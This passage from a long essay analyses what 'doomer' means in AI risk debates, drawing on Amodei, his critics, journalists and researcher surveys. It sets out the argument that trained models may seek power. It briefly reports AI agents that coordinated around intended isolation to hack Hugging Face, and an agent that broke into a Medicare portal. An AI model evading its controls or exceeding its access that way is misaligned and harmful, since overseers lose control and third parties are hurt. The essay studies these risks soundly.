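The article's evidence concerns the labour market. The Yale Budget Lab, which has tracked AI's effect on employment since ChatGPT's release, found no major disruption across the economy, and Anthropic's own researchers found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers highly exposed to AI since late 2022. These findings are evidence against the claim that mass unemployment has already arrived. They are much weaker evidence against a ten-year forecast, and they have no bearing on whether AI might cause human extinction, which was the subject of what McKibben signed.

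The Dossier also makes two complaints that are hard to reconcile. It says the central claim is "testable right now" and has failed the test, but later says the prophecy is "structured to be unfalsifiable". Perhaps it means that alarmists make a claim about the present, see it fail, and replace it with one about the future. That would be a reasonable criticism of anyone who did it, but the Dossier would need to show a particular person doing so with AI.

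Finally, it argues that the prophecy is self-fulfilling, because employers who expect AI to replace junior staff stop hiring them. Like the same argument against talk of inevitable doom, this one holds only if people's choices affect the outcome.

### Amodei's definition

Sacks had used the word while rebutting one of Amodei's forecasts. In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI. His first piece of advice in it is to avoid "doomerism", by which he means the belief that doom is inevitable and, "more generally, thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way".

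The first half of that definition is fatalism. The second half is about how people think and talk. Here Amodei complains about sensational social media accounts, language that sounds like religion or science fiction, and demands for "extreme actions" without evidence to justify them. He blames these voices for a political backlash. The two halves describe different people, because someone who demands extreme actions presumably thinks they would help, and so doesn't think doom is inevitable.

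The word comes back later in the essay, in the discussion of what Amodei calls autonomy risks, meaning the danger that AI systems will act on goals of their own. There he attributes a third view to "many who adopt the doomerism" he has described, that the training of powerful AI will "inevitably lead them to seek power or deceive humans". He sets out the argument for it in steps:

- Developers train a model to achieve many different goals in many different environments, such as writing an app or designing a drug.
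- Gaining power helps with nearly all of these goals.
- The model therefore acquires a general tendency to seek power, or else works out afresh in each task that power would help.
- It treats the real world as one more task, and seeks power there at humanity's expense.

Amodei says that this argument is the basis of predictions that AI will "inevitably destroy humanity". But even if each step is certain, it follows only that AI will destroy humanity if developers train it in this way. To conclude that doom is inevitable, one must also believe that somebody will train such a system whatever anyone else does, and Amodei doesn't show that the people he is criticising believe this.

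His own objection is that the argument is too vague to count as proof. In his experience, people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often a neat theory about them turns out to be wrong. He also thinks the argument tacitly assumes that an AI will pursue a single narrow goal with complete consistency, whereas real models pick up a wide range of humanlike personalities from the text they learn from. He accepts a milder version, in which models behave in strange ways, some of those behaviours will be persistent and destructive, and very capable models that nobody can control well could threaten humanity's existence. But he rejects the idea that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles".

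With the words "or even probable", Amodei extends his objection well beyond fatalism. He now disagrees with any researcher who thinks on theoretical grounds that AI will more likely than not go wrong, even one who works full-time to prevent it. He doesn't call such a researcher a doomer, and he says that many people have thought soberly about these risks for years. But because the passage began with doomerism, a hurried reader could easily miss the difference between the researcher and a doomer.

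| Text | Whom the speaker is attacking | What the speaker attributes to them | Fatalism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen's a16z essay, June 2023 | People who fear extinction, social harm or job losses, and paid safety experts | Likelihood, policy, self-interest | No |
| Andreessen, October 2023 | Believers in "existential risk" and deceleration (without the word "doomer") | Gloom, policy | No |
| Sacks, June 2025, in Struyk | A "doomer cult" | Job losses, low growth, policy | No |
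| The Dossier, June 2026 | Sanders, McKibben and others | Job losses, likelihood, policy | No |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Unnamed people | Inevitability, a quasi-religious manner, policy, power-seeking from training | Yes, in the first half of the definition |

These quotations show that each usage exists, but not how common it is, because prominent people who say memorable things about doomers aren't a representative sample of everyone who uses the word. Finding out whether most speakers mean fatalism would require classifying every use in a defined body of text, such as a year of congressional testimony or of posts on one platform.

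### What Amodei's critics object to

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but not with its treatment of people who are more worried than Amodei is. In *On The Adolescence of Technology* he says that "doomerism" is "clearly used as a slur", or at the very least an ad hominem attack, and that "quasi-religious" serves the same purpose. He is right that calling a belief quasi-religious is no evidence against it. Amodei also quotes none of the language he finds off-putting, so readers can't judge it. But Mowshowitz makes the same kind of attack when he points out that Andreessen has called AI the "Philosopher's Stone" and that Amodei's company is named Anthropic. Besides using these labels, Amodei argues against the power-seeking claim at some length.

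Zvi Mowshowitz also endorses a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who objects to the labels and thinks the essay fails to engage with the actual arguments for high risk. Some people who put the risk at 50% are sensationalists and others have worked through the arguments carefully, so criticising the sensationalists doesn't show that the estimate is wrong. Greenblatt and Mowshowitz also complain that Amodei reasons about AI systems only modestly beyond today's, while the case for high risk is mainly about far more capable ones. This seems fair, because much of Amodei's evidence comes from the behaviour of current models, and whether it carries over to much more powerful ones is part of the dispute.

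The sharpest disagreement is over the "hidden assumption" of a single narrow goal. Rob Bensinger replied that the people Amodei has in mind had already explained their position in a book. MIRI called Amodei's version a common misconception and quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to Yudkowsky, pessimists often use the example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips because it keeps the explanation simple. He argues that an AI with the goal of making both paperclips and staples, or with a hundred different goals, would lead to the same result, because power would help it achieve any of them.

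The critics have the better of this exchange, though not entirely. Amodei calls the assumption hidden, so pointing out that nobody states it doesn't answer him, since an argument can depend on a premise its supporters would deny. Yudkowsky gives a stronger reply by explaining why the number of goals doesn't matter. But he doesn't address the other half of Amodei's objection, that real models may not pursue goals in a consistent, calculating way at all. Mowshowitz responds to that half, arguing that an AI with virtues or rules in place of goals would also find power useful, and that the quirks of current models will disappear as models improve. The second claim is a prediction, and Amodei's evidence about personalities is directly relevant to it.

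Amodei didn't invent the pessimists' "inevitably", since Mowshowitz uses a form of the word himself. He writes that it is "completely inevitable as a default" that some AI systems will become misaligned in ways that make them dangerous. But a default is what happens if nobody intervenes, and Mowshowitz goes on to say that if catastrophe doesn't come, it will be because "we acted wisely and stopped it". A reader who stops at "inevitable" will take him for a fatalist, when he is claiming, in terms of the probabilities used earlier, that p0 is close to 1 and that p1 can be a good deal lower.

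Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at MIRI, made the harshest of these replies, which Zvi quotes at length. Stewart thought Amodei was following an industry habit of caricaturing critics as "crazy weirdos" without naming them, so that he could always deny having meant any particular person. The complaint about names is a good one, because Amodei names no pessimists but does name someone at the opposite extreme, the view that AI could never turn on people. In a footnote, he says this view is not a straw man and that the computer scientist Yann LeCun holds it.

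Stewart also accuses the industry of reversing the burden of proof by demanding certainty that a project will destroy the world before it will change course. This overstates the position in Amodei's essay. Amodei says that a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to accept significant costs, and asks for stronger evidence before governments impose heavy costs on everyone else. MIRI plainly thinks his threshold is too high, but it isn't certainty. Stewart also discussed the essay on Liron Shapira's podcast, in an episode with a chapter on the "inevitability" straw man (Shapira, in *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*).

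### Are the fatalists on the other side?

Critics sometimes accuse accelerationists of defeatism in turn. In the forum discussion *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, one participant describes telling effective accelerationists that the universe's tendency to increase entropy doesn't make entropy good. He says they changed the subject and told him that fighting the universe was pointless because he would lose. He calls this defeatism and finds it odd in a movement that presents itself as brave.

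The movement's writing gives him some support. Beff's post starts from a claim in physics, that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy and turn it into entropy. It presents life, intelligence and capitalism as examples, and says effective accelerationism "aims to follow the 'will of the universe'". Beff also calls central control of something as complicated as a civilisation "practically impossible", and "doomed to failure" where regulators rely on models that humans can understand. Under the post, a reader asks how we would feel about a doctor who refused to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wanted her nutrients back.

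But Beff also complains that over-regulation slows progress, so he must think that regulation has an effect. A "bias" in physics is only a tendency, and the movement aims to speed progress up, which would be pointless if nothing could change the pace. An accelerationist who took the will of the universe literally would have no reason to build anything, just as Cicero's sick man has no reason to call a doctor if fate has already settled whether he recovers.

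Beff says that the movement has no particular allegiance to biological life, and that intelligence will have to move to other materials to spread to the stars. He looks forward to this, but many people would consider the replacement of humanity a catastrophe, and they will read his notes as a claim that physics favours it. Read that way, the notes are closer to fatalism about doom than anything in the texts by Andreessen, Sacks or Amodei.

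Andreessen, by contrast, thinks that governments could stop AI, but only by doing terrible harm to society. In the a16z essay he says that the AI cat is "already out of the bag" and that AI will be everywhere, like air. But he also says that AI will accelerate "if we let it", and that stopping it would take so much oppression that "we would not have a society left to protect". He wrote the essay because he worried that Washington might try something of the kind.

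Sacks sounds more like a fatalist. He said in June 2025 that resisting AI is "kind of like telling the tides to stop" and that the right thing is to prepare for it. In the same talk he warned that China was only three to six months behind the United States (Struyk). This warning seems to conflict with the tide comparison, because if rules can make a country lose its lead, they do affect AI development, at least in that country. The two statements are compatible if he means that a single government can't prevent AI from arriving somewhere in the world but can affect who gets it first. That is a reasonable belief, but it leaves open what several governments could do together.

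Amodei is the only one of the four who argues against that possibility. He calls the passage to powerful AI "inevitable" in his opening paragraph, and towards the end he calls the idea of stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if one company stopped, others would build it nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. Nobody could persuade those countries to stop, he says, because the technology is too valuable and there is no meaningful way to enforce an agreement. These are all claims about how companies and states behave, and the last is the most open to challenge. MIRI's draft agreement is an attempt to provide that enforcement through declared and monitored chip facilities. It might not work, but the lack of an enforcement system today doesn't show that nobody can build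 one.

Amodei makes exceptions even to this view. He sees a path to a "slight moderation" of AI development, in which democracies deny chips and chip-making equipment to autocracies for a few years and use the lead to build AI more carefully. He says in a footnote that export controls "appear to mostly just work". So he thinks people can affect when AI arrives and who builds it, and doubts only that they can prevent it. By September 2026, the heads of major AI companies were publicly calling for a pause.

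His warning about self-fulfilling beliefs also applies here, since companies that are sure their rivals will race have a reason to race too. They may still be right about their rivals, and a company that stopped on its own might lose.

The belief that AI development is inevitable extends beyond accelerationists and laboratories. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, which criticizes both effective altruism and effective accelerationism, describes "AI doomers" as believing that superintelligence is bound to come and must be developed slowly enough to benefit humans. That description fits Amodei and some safety researchers, who are fatalistic about AI's arrival but try to influence its consequences. It is a poor description of people who want a permanent ban.

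The countercharge is therefore right about development, at least for Sacks and with qualifications for Amodei. It is wrong about catastrophe. Amodei more or less believes someone will build superintelligence whatever anyone does, but he thinks people can make it safer. Many of the pessimists he criticises think people can stop development, but doubt that anyone can make AI built by current methods safe.

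This may be why each side thinks the other is fatalistic. When a pessimist says superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal, a listener who is sure someone will build it concludes that the pessimist has given up. The pessimist hears Amodei say that nobody can stop the technology and concludes that Amodei is resigned to disaster. But Amodei thinks the odds are good if people act carefully, and that better training, tools for looking inside models, and legislation can all improve them.

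## How journalists and critics of AI hype use the word

Many journalists use "doomer" because they need a short name for people who warn about AI, not because they intend an insult. Critics of AI hype use it as a criticism, usually complaining that doomers believe the industry's claims about how powerful AI will soon be and help to spread them.

### A name for a camp

Garrison Lovely opened a feature for MIT Technology Review with the line "It's a weird time to be an AI doomer." The opening also appears in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, on his newsletter Obsolete. He had interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, after a bad few months for their cause. OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many people in August 2025, and many were talking about an AI bubble.

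Lovely describes the doomers as a small but influential community who believe AI could get so good that it would be very bad for humanity. He adds that many of them prefer to call themselves advocates for AI safety, and that they think the industry could end up with systems it can't control "absent more regulation". They are not fatalists, because they are warning about what could happen without more regulation and they want that regulation.

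The White House officials Lovely quotes use "doomer" for a claim about timing. After GPT-5 came out, David Sacks said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", and Sriram Krishnan said that the notion of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong". But Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Lovely that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said AGI would be a huge deal even if it might take 30 years. Most of the people Lovely spoke to had lengthened their timelines slightly, and one of them, Jeffrey Ladish, was thankful for the extra time. A disappointing model is some evidence about when AGI will arrive, but little evidence about whether people could control it.

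TechTarget defines "doomerism" strictly, to cover only an extreme subset of safety advocates, but doesn't keep to that definition. Two sections later, it quotes Jesse McCrosky, a data scientist at Mozilla, complaining about a distraction from the harms that AI already does, and inserts "AI doomerism" in square brackets as the subject of his sentence. His complaint would apply to anyone who gives priority to long-term risks, including someone who thinks extinction unlikely. By the end, the article treats doomerism as an example of "sensational discourse", and a reader could easily forget that the word was meant for only a few people.

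The word "doomer" has become ordinary enough for a defender of the camp to use it. In *Will AI Kill You?*, a guide for general readers from September 2026, Jesse Singal calls Yudkowsky the godfather of the "doomer" camp and drops the quotation marks from then on. He doesn't define the word, so readers have to infer its meaning from the context, which is that some people expect superintelligence to bring abundance and others fear a catastrophe. Singal describes himself as "pretty worried" and spends part of the article defending the second group against what he calls the Weirdo Argument, which dismisses their claims because many of them have unusual private lives.

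Editors like the word "doomers" because it fits in a headline, unlike "people who think AI could be catastrophic unless governments regulate it". Readers can also tell from it that there is a fight and which side the article is about. The obvious replacement, "AI safety advocates", is longer and too broad, since it covers people who think the danger is small as well as people who think it is overwhelming. Lovely's article corrects any false impression its title gives, but people who see only the title miss the correction.

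### The Atlantic's "sort of fatalism"

One journalist does use the word in something close to its fatalist sense. In his Atlantic article *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, Wong (2025) wrote that the doomers were tilting towards "a sort of fatalism". As evidence he quoted Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, who said "We've run out of time". According to Wong, Soares meant that the industry is moving too fast for sufficient technological safeguards to be put in place, and that all that is left is to raise the alarm.

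Soares is giving up on safeguards here, but not on restraint, and raising the alarm makes sense only if somebody can respond to it. Wong also quotes Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, who said that we were two years away from something we "could" lose control over and that AI companies "still have no plan" to prevent it. That complaint would make little sense if Tegmark thought no plan could work.

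Wong hedges with "a sort of", and "We've run out of time" does sound final on its own. The headline is less precise, since "doomier" makes fatalism sound like a stronger form of pessimism.

### Marcus's own goal

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that the large language models behind today's chatbots are much less capable than their makers claim. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, from March 2026, he accused the doomers of having helped the companies they feared.

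Marcus thinks the damage began when doomers announced that LLMs would soon transform the world, which gave AI companies free publicity and helped make them rich. The White House came to believe that LLMs were critical to the nation's survival. Then Dario Amodei resisted the use of Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones with no human in the loop. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, turned to Sam Altman of OpenAI, who signed what Marcus calls a weak contract full of loopholes. Marcus says that governments now want to use unreliable systems in war and that people may die as a result. He also fears that nobody will listen to warnings when real AGI arrives.

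Marcus quotes at length from an essay by Casey Mock about "three years of doomer propaganda". Mock says that doomers' predictions have been wrong "nearly without exception" and compares their method to fan fiction. He also criticizes them for treating people in power as game pieces who will respond sensibly to a carefully constructed argument. In his account, they prepared for uncontrollable AI but failed to consider what impulsive or dishonest politicians would do after hearing that AI was the hinge of history.

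Mock accuses the doomers of too much faith in persuasion, which is nearly the opposite of fatalism. Marcus's charge is also incompatible with fatalism, because he believes the doomers' campaign had a large effect in the wrong direction (in the notation used earlier, p1 is higher than p0). The writer Ben Landau-Taylor made a similar charge 14 months earlier in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), which describes a coalition that wants to slow AI down but has only ever sped it up.

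The evidence for the own goal is mostly the order of events. Marcus says only that Hegseth was so aggressive "perhaps in part" because of the hype, and that doomers "often exacerbated" it. To show that doomers made the difference, he would need evidence that officials had listened to them rather than to the companies' salesmen or to people worried about China. These influences would be hard to separate, since Amodei runs one of the companies and also issues some of the best-known warnings.

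The charge of overselling also depends on the forecasts being wrong. In a draft from the summer of 2025, Marcus argued that timelines of two to three years to AGI didn't "pass the sniff test", because LLMs failed at telling the time, counting letters and following the rules of chess. Those timelines haven't run out yet, and models have improved a great deal since. Mock's "nearly without exception" already looks less accurate in one respect. Singal recounts that in July 2026, a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another found ways to coordinate and hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. Doomers had long warned that an AI could do serious damage without malice, by pursuing a task single-mindedly, and Singal regards the hack as a clear example with much lower stakes. The hack is the kind of event they predicted, though it doesn't show that AI will kill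 anyone.

Marcus says that he isn't a doomer, but he thinks society should work much harder on AI safety and that even 10 to 20 years is "not a lot" of time. If he also supported restrictive regulation, he would be at least a candidate for the "doomer cult" as Sacks defines it. Marcus differs from the people he criticises in how soon he expects AGI to arrive and how much of the industry's talk he believes.

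### When the doomers are the companies

A reader's comment under Marcus's post calls this sort of alarm "criti-hype", meaning criticism that takes the boasts of a technology's promoters at face value. Prospect groups boosters with doomers on similar grounds, and argues that the right response to a figure like Evan Hubinger's 10% is to question the framing rather than the number. The presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* said only "Wow. Oh my god." when Geoffrey Hinton called the figure "not unreasonable".

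Prospect thinks AI poses real risks, including stolen intellectual property, lost jobs, energy-hungry data centres and the growing power of AI companies. It also wants regulation but worries, in the words of the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, that rules built around "a future fantasy" will miss "where the real power lies". The only claim of inevitability it objects to is the industry's, which treats technical progress as something like a law of nature. Many of the people Prospect calls doomers also reject this idea of development inevitability.

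Grouping people by their belief in AI's power can put opponents in the same camp. An arms manufacturer and a disarmament campaigner both believe that missiles work, but that does not put them on the same side. Prospect is more convincing when it says that interviewers treat insiders of both kinds with too much awe and give sceptics less of a hearing.

The computer scientist Cal Newport criticizes only the companies. In *Dear AI Companies* (June 2026), he calls their habit of publishing frightening forecasts about their own products "doom trolling." He asks readers to imagine Ford reporting that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this as long as "less cautious" carmakers exist. Newport thought a report Anthropic had just published on AI systems that improve themselves was no less absurd.

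Newport argues that if the companies believe their products might destroy the economy or the species, they should stop at once and put all their resources into stopping everyone else. If they don't believe it, he says, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. This leaves out Amodei's position that a careful company can make the outcome safer by staying in the race. Newport could reply that this is Ford's excuse, and that a company that really believed it would at least campaign to stop its rivals. Several AI company heads called for a pause in September, which partly meets that demand but not his demand that they stop at once.

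One of Newport's readers objects that fossil fuel companies in the 1970s knew their business was dangerous and did their best to hide it. The comparison is awkward for Newport because it shows that companies can sincerely believe in a danger and carry on for the money, which his two possibilities don't allow for. But it is also awkward for the reader, since AI companies advertise the danger instead of hiding it, and that difference needs explaining.

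Newport's post never uses the word "doomer". He asks the companies to stop posing as reluctant stewards of "an inevitable technology", so the inevitability he complains about is again that of AI's arrival. A later New York Times column by Newport attributed apocalyptic talk to "Rationalists", the movement around Yudkowsky. It is Singal's guide that describes the column as an attack on "the doomers" and Newport as "a leading anti-doomer". A reader would reasonably think that Newport had chosen the label.

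Korman's *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (2026), about an OpenAI agent that broke into a Medicare portal, also blames the companies. According to its subtitle, the real danger from AI is mundane, and the laboratories are making it worse with their "fixation on a coming machine god". The page's web address contains a blunter version of the headline, "the doomers are the risk", so "doomer" here can mean someone who builds the most powerful AI in the world.

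Among the critics' articles, Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* comes closest to a charge of fatalism. Responding to the extinction warnings by Hubinger and his colleague Jacob Coxon, it dismisses the warnings as laughable claims about current AI and notes that almost everyone who makes them keeps working on it (Coxon had resigned). It argues that alarmists inside the industry want people to accept AI as inevitable and debate how to build it instead of whether to. It says these alarmists "definitely do not believe in" a future where humans collectively refuse a technology that could kill them.

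This is an accusation of fatalism about AI's arrival. It fits Amodei but not MIRI, whose draft agreement is meant to let people refuse the technology together, as the writer hopes they can. Although Defector and the people The Dossier calls "perma-moratorium doomers" disagree completely about whether AI could kill everyone, they both believe humanity can refuse the technology.

### Pinker and Alexander

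In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, published by Quillette (Pinker, 2026). He writes that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous", and his first example is the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips. According to the subtitle, the dangers of AI are real but "doomerism may be counterproductive".

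"Preposterous" describes likelihood and "counterproductive" describes effects. Neither word implies that Alexander believes nothing can be done. Pinker's first argument in the letter, which Alexander quotes in his reply, is that doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and has to learn about the world through observation and experiment. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the letter, adds his view that doom scenarios are based on confusing intelligence with a desire to dominate.

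Pinker was making objections of this kind years earlier. In a statement in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that people worried about AI start from a couple of assumptions and add one dubious step after another. In September, Alexander posted a hostile list of Pinker's alleged attacks, which includes calling these people paranoid and saying they fear AI because they are male, but even that list doesn't mention fatalism.

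Alexander answers the first argument by saying that Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would become much more capable, and that each new model proved him wrong. He cites research in which a single general factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on a benchmark that includes tests of grammar, trivia and programming. He also mentions a 2017 joke paper which argued that machines could never be "larger" than humans, because objects can be large in some ways and small in others. A cruise ship is plainly larger than a person, and Alexander thinks "smarter" works the same way.

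This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence can't be compared across systems, and Pinker has admitted that he underestimated language models. But it doesn't answer his other objection, because a general factor in test scores isn't evidence about whether a very capable AI would want to harm anyone. The two men are arguing about what AI could become and do, not about whether people can prevent it.

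Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than their tone suggests. According to IT之家, Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. Alexander wants better safety research and international agreements to slow AI down. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a commentary written in Rand's voice, tells them they agree that AI is dangerous and needs regulation but shouldn't be banned. They don't agree completely, since slowing AI down goes further than oversight, but neither man has given up.

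Pinker's longer article in November opens with the ending of *AI 2027* in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) calls the scenario a "forecast of an AI doomsday" and reports that Alexander has put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three. For the higher figure, Pinker links to a post whose address includes the words "not as much of a doomer". Robbins quotes Pinker's description of such estimates as "moods with decimal points". This complaint, that the estimates have no proper basis, would apply equally to an estimate of 1%.

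Pinker comes nearest to fatalism in his title, which he borrowed from Tom Lehrer's cheerful song about nuclear war and turned into a question. He has also worried about how talk of doom affects listeners, which is a separate matter from what the person warning them believes. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (Freitas-Groff, 2018) lists the "cumulative psychological effects" of such talk among Pinker's arguments at the time.

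### What studies of AI news have counted

All these uses come from particular writers. A count of how news articles use "doomer" would show which uses are typical, but nobody appears to have published one. Researchers have measured how often the news presents AI as dangerous, but that doesn't show how journalists use the word.

The most detailed of these studies, *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024), covers 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A program labelled each sentence that mentioned AI with "semantic frames", which are standard descriptions of a kind of situation, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the *Warning* frame became about three times as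 common.

Two people also read 400 of the danger sentences, half from each period, and judged whether AI was the source of the danger, its remedy or neither. The share in which AI was the source rose from 35% to 64% for one reader and from 31% to 67.5% for the other. Much of the increase came from specific worries such as fraud, but sentences about broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled.

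A prediction that AI will kill us unless governments act would count as danger from AI, and so would a prediction that it will kill us whatever they do. The difference is also easy to miss because the program analyzed only sentences that mention AI explicitly. If a journalist wrote that AI could end humanity and then added, "But a treaty would prevent this", the program would skip the second sentence. The sample stops at the end of May 2023, just before Marc Andreessen published his essay about doomers, and excludes subscription newspapers such as the New York Times.

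Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, come closer to the policy question. They analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed 57 AI professionals. They identify three main debates: how people create AI, whether it has something like a mind, and how to use it. The third includes whether to slow down or speed up AI development. They also describe earlier work by Gilardi and others, who divided AI news into four narratives: existential risk, effective accelerationism, immediate societal risks and balanced risks. Lovely's doomers and Wong's would both belong under existential risk.

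None of these classifications separates pessimism from fatalism. They can show that AI news became more alarming after ChatGPT, but not whether it became more hopeless, or how often journalists use "doomer" to mean someone who has given up.

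## What people called doomers believe: surveys and stated positions

About half of the AI researchers who answered a large recent survey put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, though three-quarters put it below 25%. People who run such surveys rarely ask whether anything could lower the chance, so the results are much better evidence about pessimism than about fatalism.

### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

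The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a 10% response rate, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

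In one question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, double the 2023 figure, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or below and another quarter answered above 25%, some as high as 100%. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

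How many of these researchers count as doomers depends on the probability of catastrophe used as the threshold. About half do at 10%, but at most a quarter, and probably far fewer, do if the threshold is more than 80%, as the forum writer Ruby once assumed. The median respondent, at 10%, is "AGI-wary" on Rob Bensinger's scale but isn't a pessimist in the strict sense, because they think a catastrophe is unlikely.

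Many researchers are both hopeful and worried. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the report on the 2023 survey, found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in an earlier round of the survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In some of them, respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task. If other sceptics also declined, respondents would be more worried than the field as a whole, and this can't be ruled out with a 10% response rate. AI Impacts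 thinks its sample also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. That could bias the results the other way, if those researchers are more worried than academics. The answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them.

A researcher can give a high estimate of extinction risk and still worry more about something else. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. In AI Impacts' survey, 83% said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

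Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a much lower figure, putting the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The gap is partly because AI Impacts also counted permanent disempowerment and set no deadline in its general question. The results that Portfolio gives from the institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel are about how fast AI will advance, not the risk of extinction. None of these surveys reports separate figures for people who work on AI safety, the group that "doomer" usually refers to.

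In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models AI Impacts' question and got the same 10% figure. Kauk warns that the models probably reflect published expert polls in their training data, so the result isn't independent support for the researchers' estimate.

### Do surveys ask whether anything would help?

AI Impacts' question measures how likely people think a catastrophe is. It doesn't measure fatalism, so a fatalist and a campaigner for a treaty could both answer "10%".

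Two other questions in the survey come a little closer to measuring fatalism. AI Impacts found that 72% of respondents wanted more or much more research on AI safety. It also asked what global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, and 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one, and 29% the current one. Respondents who chose a different pace must think that pace affects something, but that may be jobs or medicine rather than the risk of extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is unavoidable could still prefer faster development because it might produce a cure for cancer before then.

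These answers show that people can give a high risk estimate without supporting a slowdown. Even if everyone who preferred a slower pace was among the 51% who put the risk at 10% or more, about 17% of respondents gave such an estimate without wanting to slow down. That is a third of the people above the lower threshold for being a doomer.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the survey, says 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Almost 40% thought developers should slow down work on the most advanced systems, and nearly half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*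 (Sandle, 2026), which may describe the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. With so few respondents, each percentage could be off by about 10 points even if Cybernews had chosen the researchers at random.

The study by Saeri and colleagues comes closest to a test for fatalism. In late 2025 they asked 272 AI experts to judge 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds, and could read one another's reasons and revise their ratings. For each risk in their field, they estimated the chance of a catastrophe both if governments and organisations carry on as they are and if those bodies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks. A single p(doom) figure leaves out these two probabilities, p0 and p1.

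| Risk | Carrying on as now (p0) | With efforts (p1) | Effect of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 points |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 9 points |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 10 points |
| AI that pursues the wrong goals | about 17% | 9% | 8 points |

These experts thought that modest efforts would remove roughly half of the risk in the table and make the harm from all 24 risks less severe, whereas fatalists would have expected those efforts to make no difference. They also assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks to AI developers and governments, under a definition of responsibility that included being able to do something about them.

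The study has two weaknesses as a test, however. Its threshold for a catastrophe was a million deaths, a $100 billion loss, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion, so an expert could think that people can prevent many such catastrophes and still be a fatalist about extinction. The wording of the second scenario also makes it hard to give a fatalist's answer, because an effort that achieves nothing isn't cost-effective. A better question would name a measure, such as a licensing law, and let the experts judge whether it would work.

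A few fatalists could also go unnoticed in the averages. Saeri and colleagues made their data public, so anyone could look for experts who gave the same estimates in both scenarios.

### What prominent people say and want

Everyone in this table has warned publicly about AI. Their estimates differ much more than their views on whether action is worthwhile.

| Person | Estimate of the risk | Time or condition | What the person wants or does |
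|---|---|---|---|
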